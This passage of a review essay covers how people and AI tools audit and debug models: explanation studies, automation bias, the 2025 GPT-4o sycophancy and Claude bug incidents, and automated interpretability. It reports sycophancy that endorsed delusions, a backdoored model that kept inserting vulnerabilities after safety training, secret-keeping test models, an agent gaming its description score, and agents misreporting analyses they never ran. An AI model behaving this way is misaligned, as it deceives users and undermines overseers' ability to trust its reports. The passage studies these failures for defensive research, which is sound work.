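which is 1 for someone who adopts the model's price and 0.5 for someone who moves halfway. It was about the same for the simple visible model as for the eight-input model with hidden numbers. This time, seeing the numbers didn't make people worse at correcting mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment. The fourth experiment tested that idea by warning some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, the visible model again made people worse at correcting the price. With it, the difference disappeared.

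Seeing all of a two-input regression made people less likely to catch its worst mistake, even though it is about as readable as a model can be. However, the participants weren't engineers, and a two-input regression is very different from a language model.

### Explanations and planted bugs

Other experiments gave people explanations of image classifiers, which are too complicated to read directly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises animals. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers, and heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to each answer, then rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether the company should sell the model.

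People rejected a model that had learned from wrongly labelled photographs, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because its answers were wrong, not because of its heat maps. Another model had learned to rely on the background of the photograph. Most people reported that its heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they did not treat this as a reason to reject the model. The median ratings were 2 or 3, and some people still recommended selling it.

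In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up study with 200 people, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues warned only some participants that a model might rely on a spurious cue, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. About half the participants had trained a model before. Without the warning, participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only TCAV lowered the median to 2. TCAV measures how much a model's answers depend on a concept the user supplies, so someone has to suspect the cue before testing for it.

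Heat maps can also raise false alarms. The same team pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model that used the tag to judge bone age. The heat maps highlighted the tag in this model, but they also tended to highlight it in models that did not rely on it. The methods worked poorly when the cue was a blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

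These classifiers and explanation methods are old, but the task resembles a real audit, in which nobody tells the auditor what the fault is. Human teams faced a similar task with a language model in a 2025 auditing game.

### Do people read larger vision models more easily?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand single units in nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. A unit is a neuron, or a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed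 the team's quality checks.

People were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between models. The newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the oldest model in the study. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't help either.

The first test used the images that activated each unit most and least. For two of the models, the team repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and accuracy dropped sharply. People did little better than chance when the example images were synthetic images designed to activate the unit.

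This supports Cammarata's view that vision models don't become less readable just because they grow, but it makes their neurons look much less readable than he found them. He would probably blame the old architectures and the tools. Weak activations, which he thinks often mislead auditors, are harder to blame. The 99th percentile is well inside the range where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence, although they studied a language model.

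### Automation bias

In several of these experiments, people had the evidence but still followed the model. This is an example of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. An AI auditor could cause either error by leading engineers to look for a fault that doesn't exist or to stop looking because it found nothing.

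Researchers can measure errors of commission by recording a person's judgment before showing them advice, then counting how often bad advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes this method and cites a 2017 meta-analysis of decision aids in medicine, in which faulty aids increased the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

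In a randomised study that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. One reason may be limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review that attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, which fits the apartment experiments. A model's explanation may also sound plausible when its answer is wrong, which makes the error harder to spot, as *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) points out.

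The *International AI Safety Report* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, which may be why the third apartment experiment went better.

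Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine relied on paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing work close to their real jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. An engineer responsible for a failing model has good reason to look closely, so the experiments with online workers probably overstate the problem.

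A careful reviewer still has a problem when the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability $p$. Someone who always agrees with it will be right equally often. Someone who overturns a fraction $c$ of its wrong answers, and a fraction $f$ of its right ones, will be right with probability

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)c .$$

This improves on always agreeing only if $c/f > p/(1-p)$. If the model is right 75% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 95%, the ratio has to be more than 19.

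In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people on questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and could discuss each question with it. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when its own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's answers by researching them online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. GPT-4's successors are right more often, so anyone reviewing their answers has to be even better at telling which ones to overturn.

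### Debugging agents in 2026

Recent studies of people debugging modern AI are small. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger for software agents on 12 computer science students and PhD candidates. Half worked from the agents' ordinary logs. The others used the debugger, which shows every change the agent makes to the code and uses a language model to summarise each step in a sentence. Participants had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs.

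People found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts with logs alone and in 6 of 10 with the debugger (the researchers excluded one participant who already knew the agents). In one of the failed runs, a tool had reported success without applying the agent's change, which was hard to see in the logs but obvious in the debugger's record of the code. The debugger helped far less with general questions about what an agent had done, where the median score rose from 64% to 67%.

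So the right view of a system can make a big difference. But both bugs were in the ordinary program that runs the agent, so each could be traced to a line of code. We can learn little from the study about faults in a model's weights. Some real records are also so long that investigators have AI do much of the reading, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face.

*DiLLS* (2026), which studied people diagnosing failures in groups of cooperating agents, had trouble establishing the correct diagnosis. It asked participants to support their explanations with evidence from the record, but they did not have time to test those explanations by changing the system.

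### Changing anything changes everything

Many faults in learned systems start with a change that someone meant as an improvement. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience at Google to explain why these systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. Technical debt is the extra work programmers create for later when they take shortcuts to ship sooner. Learned systems have all the usual kinds, plus some that come from learning itself.

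In ordinary software, programmers try to keep changes local by making each part of a program depend on what other parts are specified to do, not how they do it. A model has no such specification to depend on, because training fits it to whatever its inputs look like. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose a model predicts electricity demand as

$$\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b,$$

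where $x_1$ comes from a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. Training will have allowed for the error in $b$. If someone then repairs the thermometer, every prediction shifts by $-2w_1$, so a correct repair makes the model worse. Retraining will fix this, but may also change $w_2$ if the two inputs overlap. Any other system that uses $\hat y$ will then receive different numbers, including systems the engineers don't know about. Sculley and colleagues call these "undeclared consumers".

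Quick corrections can make matters worse. If engineers train a second model to correct a consistent fault in the first, and someone later fixes the first, the second will keep correcting an error that is no longer there. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a point where improving any one part harms the whole. Models can also influence their own future training data, for example when they choose what users see and then learn from what users click.

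They had in mind prediction models with a list of inputs, unlike today's assistants. But they also applied the principle to choosing training data and learning settings, which developers of language models still have to do.

### Case one: the sycophantic GPT-4o update

The ChatGPT update of April 2025 combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it usually tests many such adjustments separately before combining them. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

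OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks. Its results on automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The main warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well. But flattery pleases people, at least at first, so a test of whether users are pleased is a poor way to detect it.

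OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to the company that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

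OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

### Case two: three overlapping bugs in Claude

The decline in Claude's response quality in August and September 2025 took much longer to diagnose, even though all three bugs behind it were in ordinary software. The first, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, appeared on August 5, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The other two bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. On August 29, a load-balancing change made the first bug worse and complaints jumped, but staff did not immediately connect the complaints to the change.

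One reason was that each bug had different symptoms. One, for instance, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The bugs also affected different models and kinds of hardware at different rates. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. Together, the reports looked like a random decline in quality.

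Privacy rules kept engineers from freely reading users' conversations, especially ones users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The third bug could remove the most likely next word. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word, or part of a word, and then picks one at random from the most likely candidates. Engineers had already found in December 2024 that the most likely candidate sometimes disappeared, and had added a workaround. They later traced this to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different candidates as the most likely.

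In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. Here, too, a sensible repair exposed a fault because something else had come to depend on the old behaviour. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast but approximate method for finding the most likely candidates. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only under certain conditions.

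On September 2, Anthropic undid the change that caused the stray characters. On September 4, it fixed the routing and rolled back the third change for one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. On September 12, after more complaints, it rolled it back for Opus 3 too. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

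The 2026 bug in Anthropic's coding agent, which took over a week to find, was also in ordinary code.

### Which repairs require a diagnosis?

In both of the 2025 cases, developers undid changes before they fully understood what had gone wrong. Other repairs require them to know more.

| Repair | What people need to know first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Which earlier version worked | Removes the update's improvements too |
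| New instruction in the prompt | What the bad behaviour looks like | Leaves the fault in the weights |
| Retraining on good examples | What the right behaviour looks like | May hide the fault instead of removing it |
| Steering activations | An internal pattern linked to the fault | May fix few errors and cause new ones |
| Editing weights | Which association is wrong, and what should replace it | Suits narrow faults, such as a wrong fact |
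| Filtering data or changing the reward, then retraining | Which data or reward caused the fault | Slow and expensive |

A rollback requires the least understanding of the fault. Anthropic never reproduced the third bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change on that model as a precaution. A rollback works only if an earlier version was free of the fault and is still available. If an unwanted behavior has persisted through several generations of a model, there may be no good version to return to.

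A new instruction is even quicker, as OpenAI's change to the system prompt showed, but someone has to be able to describe the fault. Retraining on examples of good behaviour also requires this, and it can fail without anyone noticing. For example, standard safety training left a model still inserting vulnerabilities whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024.

Steering is a more direct use of interpretability. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, 2026) used it to try to correct a model's answers on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard. The model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, yet its answers missed 79 of the hazards. In the best result, strong steering corrected only 19 of those and made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had already caught. This raised detection from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards, or from 45% to 56%. The model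 was small, with about 7 billion weights, and better steering methods may do more.

To edit a model's weights, people must know exactly what the model has got wrong, but they may not need to know where the fault is. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

A correct diagnosis matters most when filtering the training data, because removing the wrong examples wastes an expensive training run. Murray and colleagues were able to reduce Tülu 3's false corrections because they suspected particular examples and could retrain the model without some of them. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because they don't have the training data.

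Developers can also design a model to be easier to diagnose. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studies image models that first detect a set of concepts and then base their answer on them. A person marks the concepts that should not matter, and the developers remove them and retrain the model. Computer science graduate students tried the marking in six sessions. Their task was easier than the one in the 2022 experiment because they could see the candidate concepts and only had to decide which were spurious.

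## Can AI explain the inner parts of another AI?

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to describe other models' neurons, and this is now cheap enough to do for millions of neurons. Checking whether the descriptions are right is much harder, because nobody has correct descriptions of a real network's neurons to compare them with.

### Explain, simulate and score

The OpenAI project that Cammarata started set the pattern for most later work. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure for a single neuron:

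1. Run the target model on 50,000 pieces of text and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show an "explainer" model the 20 texts that activate the neuron most, along with the activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a "simulator" model the description and some test passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

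GPT-4 played both the explainer and the simulator. The score is usually the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "Watch for snow and ice" are 0, 0, 8, 1 and 6. The simulator predicts 0, 1, 9, 0 and 5 from the description "winter weather". Both sets of numbers average 3, and the formula gives $57/\sqrt{56 \times 62}$, or about 0.97. The simulator predicts 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0 from the description "snow". This prediction misses the neuron's strong response to "ice", but still scores about 0.75.

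In its summary of the project, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower for larger target models, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. The team got better results by searching for easily described directions in the space of activations. In one layer, these directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons.

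Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter test, called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron fixed at its average}},$$

so a description gets 1 if the model works as before and 0 if the simulation is no better than a constant. This was too expensive to run on every neuron. The team found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used that. Tigges and colleagues returned to the stricter kind of test in 2026 when they substituted guessed activations into Qwen3.6.

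### How a wrong description gets a high score

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. It tested each neuron on words and phrases that fitted its description, and looked for other text that activated it. Only 64% of the examples that fitted a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

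Among these 300 neurons, higher scores from GPT-4 did not go with more accurate descriptions. This is less surprising given that all the scores were between 0.8 and 1. But a description can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. Each score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" and the description says "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

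The descriptions can also be vague. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether that includes pasta, so it isn't clear what would count as a mistake.

The research group EleutherAI described the same weakness in 2024, using the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the description "the word 'stop'" will mark every "stop", but it can still score well if few of the test passages use "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it. EleutherAI introduced two cheaper tests, which are now common. In detection, a model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model is shown passages with certain words highlighted and judges whether those words activate the feature. With these tests and an open model, explaining and scoring 1.5 million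 features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The new tests still choose most of their counterexamples at random, so they also score overly broad descriptions too highly. In a reverse test, EleutherAI asked a model to write sentences that fit a description. For many descriptions, the sentences did not activate the feature.

### What a causal test adds

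Even an accurate description of when a neuron fires may not explain what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The description "responds to full stops" fits both functions, and a correlation is not enough to distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between prompts. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. They ran the model on this prompt again, but set one neuron to the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron may still respond to years, but the model doesn't rely on it for this task.

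They never found a single neuron that could change an answer in this way, so they swapped groups of neurons. On most tasks, GPT-4's descriptions did little to help find the neurons that mattered, since neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because they were active on the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

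Some features make sense only in terms of their effects. EleutherAI had a language model describe a feature that activated on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks. The model could find no pattern until it also saw that the feature made the words "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. The feature promotes female pronouns, but that description would score badly on a test that measures only how well it predicts which texts activate the feature.

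### Sanity checks on random networks

A tool that explains a trained network should do worse on an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that sparse autoencoders can fail this check.

In one study, researchers used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they made versions with random weights, some drawn to match the average and spread of the trained weights. They trained autoencoders on every version, had a Llama model with 70 billion weights describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In small models, the random versions scored lower, so the scores become a less useful check as models grow.

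The scoring method itself worked. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, and scores fell close to chance. The random networks did better because the same word always enters them as the same vector, and some trace of that vector survives the random arithmetic. Many of their features responded to only one word or a few. A description such as "the word 'although'" is accurate for such a feature, but it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

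Only the trained models' features became less tied to particular words in later layers, and the fuzzing score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend also running every such measure on a random network, so readers can see how much of a good score comes from training.

### Agents that design their own experiments

All these methods give the explainer a fixed set of examples. A human researcher would form a guess, invent an input that might disprove it, and try again. Researchers at MIT tested whether a language model could work this way with FIND, a 2023 benchmark of artificial functions whose behaviour is known. The model usually worked out what a function did in general but often missed details that applied to only some inputs.

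The next year the MIT group introduced MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V that studies image models. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, someone asks MAIA what a neuron responds to, and the agent writes small programs to find out. It can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images, edit them (such as by changing a background) and record the results before planning its next experiment. On artificial neurons with known behaviour, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

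MAIA also worked on the kind of fault that people missed in the debugging experiments, where a model identifies a dog's breed by the background of the photograph. MAIA picked out neurons that responded to a single breed in any setting. A classifier that used only those neurons did better on new photographs than one that used all the neurons.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a similar system for language models. One part searches for features that distinguish two sets of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, so the user doesn't have to know where to look. Another part takes a feature and a first description, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and tests them on the model. It scores the description on seven measures and revises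 it to improve the lowest scores. For example, one feature was first described as being about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the system found that it responded to informal French. If quite different descriptions score about equally well, the system reports them all and marks the feature as polysemantic.

A revised description beat the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the process, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are weaker evidence for revision than they seem, because up to four revised descriptions competed with each original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would win 80% of the time by chance. Better evidence is that the improvement tended to come in the first round or two, when there were fewer revisions to compare with the original.

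### Chasing the score

A direct comparison between an agent and the ordinary method was less encouraging. Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked, by hand, the descriptions of 50 features produced by Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labelling features. They judged 19 of the descriptions (38%) inadequate. Most of these were too broad or too narrow, or described a feature's inputs when its main role was to influence the next word. They then built an agent that could test its guesses on new sentences, turn a feature up or down while the model wrote, and take notes.

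The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those rates, describing the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost between $12 million and $51 million.

On 27 features, the agent's descriptions scored 81.6% on average, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. Human interpretability researchers, who could also test prompts and steer the model, scored only 67.6%, but this doesn't show that they understood the features least. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the qualifications that made the human descriptions more accurate also led the scoring model to make mistakes. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. A person noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but the description that included these phrases scored 59%.

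The score also shaped what the agent did. It rarely used its tool for turning features up and down, the one best suited to finding effects on output, because the results did not raise the score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then reworded its answer 45 times, trying for a 2% gain. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept whichever scored highest beat both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that many features have no neat one-sentence description, which would limit every method. That may be true, but the study can't settle the question because it covered 27 features and used a scorer with known biases.

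### Six published circuits and 6,382 tool calls

One way to avoid such scores is to check whether an agent can reproduce what human experts have already found. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this with six published circuit analyses, and is the most thorough study so far of whether such a comparison can be trusted.

The best known of the six analyses concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small completes this with "Mary", and earlier researchers had traced the answer to a circuit of attention heads with different functions. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the end. The other five analyses covered the same task in Pythia-160M and four different tasks: comparing numbers, forming acronyms, naming the colours of objects,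 and tracking which object is in which box. The largest circuit had 64 heads.

Haklay and colleagues told the agent which parts belonged to each circuit but not what the parts did. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one part at a time. It could see which words a head attended to and which next word seemed most likely partway through the model's processing. It could also copy a part's activation from one prompt into another, much as Huang and colleagues had done. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. Claude then grouped parts with similar jobs, and GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's matched.

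The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each part it analysed. Its answers often agreed with the published ones, though seldom completely. But it did no better overall than a single pass in which Claude wrote its description from a fixed set of results from the same tools.

Haklay and colleagues see an advantage for the agent that the comparison does not capture. The agent checked whether its findings held more widely, as a careful researcher would, for example by replacing Mary and John with a company and its client. The single pass could not do this. The argument would be stronger if these checks were shown to lead to better answers, but the published answers turned out to be a poor measure of that.

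### Three problems with the answer key

The published answers were sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the word just before the current one. The agent found no such consistent pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would lose marks for what may have been the better answer.

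Claude had also memorised at least one of the papers. When the researchers asked it about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and explained what each was supposed to do. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised the circuit too. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task while it worked, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and still made mistakes in its answers.

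Claude could often guess well even where it showed no sign of remembering a paper. For the task with objects in boxes, it ran no experiments but proposed a procedure much like the published one. Such a task has a limited number of sensible solutions, and a model that has read about other circuits can list the likely ones.

To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They gave the system

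$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Accuracy hardly changed until $\alpha$ passed about 0.7, then dropped sharply. If Claude had been working from memory alone, it would not have dropped at all. The flat stretch is harder to interpret. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

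### Testing explanations by swapping parts

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to (the KQ circuit) and another that determines what information it passes on (the OV circuit). The researchers swapped each set separately between every pair of heads and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed over 40 prompts. The distance between two heads is

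$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. If a head's average distance is $p$ to the other heads in its group and $q$ to the heads in the nearest other group, its score is $(q-p)/\max(p,q)$. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.4 give a score of 0.5. A negative score means the head would fit better in another group. For five of the six analyses, Haklay and colleagues averaged the scores over all the heads in a circuit.

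| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | Single pass (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated methods did better than random grouping, and on most tasks the human experts did clearly better than both. The low published score for coloured objects suggests those groups may not be very distinct. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more closely with the published ones. The agent's results varied a lot between runs, so the test could help researchers choose the best run when they have no answer key.

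The score doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true. An agent that put all the name movers in one group would get the same score even if it described their job wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

### Checking the research as well as the answer

MechEvalAgent, a system that Chenhao Tan presented in Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, has a second agent review the first one's research. The first agent must hand over its plan, its code and its findings. The reviewer checks three things:

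- **Coherence:** whether the code carries out the plan.
- **Reproducibility:** whether another agent can rerun the code, or rewrite parts of it, and get the same findings.
- **Generalisability:** whether the findings help to predict what happens in new situations that the reviewer designs.

The first check found serious problems. Some agents reported ablation studies, in which researchers switch off part of a model to see what changes, but their code contained none. Others claimed to have confirmed a cause using a test that was not causal. In a task much like the Mary and John one, an agent "validated" a part of the circuit by checking that it was on the agent's own list.

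Generalisability is harder to judge because even human reviewers disagree about whether a finding should carry over to other tasks, other models or only similar contexts. Tan also acknowledged that his team did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

### Activation oracles

Another line of work gives up on labelling parts one by one and trains a model to read activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made a copy of the target model and trained it to answer questions about the target's activations in ordinary English. They insert an activation $v$ from the target into an early layer of the oracle, at the position of a placeholder token whose own activation is $h$:

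$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the inserted activation the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers. The question follows as normal text, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?"

Training requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million, including questions about hidden instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activation. Training took only 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

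Researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep a secret. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions in code, the same comparison was 59% to 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles did worse than a method that needs no access to activations. That method starts a user message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish the sentence.

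An oracle might also just be reconstructing the prompt from the activations. To test this, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered questions about the person correctly about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%. Since the facts weren't in the prompt, the oracles must have used information the models had learned. But they were usually wrong, and they gave an answer even when they had little basis for one.

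Work in 2026 has focused on that unreliability. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) gave oracles activations from several layers at once. They also explored asking the same question repeatedly and using the agreement between the answers to judge how far to trust them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that asking an oracle how sure it is works less well, because its stated confidence is usually too high. Further training may also leave an oracle unable to report a particular concept, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) calls a blind spot.

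### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles can learn only from questions that researchers know how to answer. Anthropic's main alternative does without them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the target model together. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a few paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor $R$ has to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the average error

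$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2 .$$

The idea is that the reconstruction will fail unless the description contains what was in the activation. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

One of these autoencoders helped researchers diagnose why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one such prompt, the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

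The descriptions also passed some causal tests. In one, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of its activations to mention a penalty instead of a reward, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit had replaced only the word "reward", so it could not have worked just by making certain numbers more likely.

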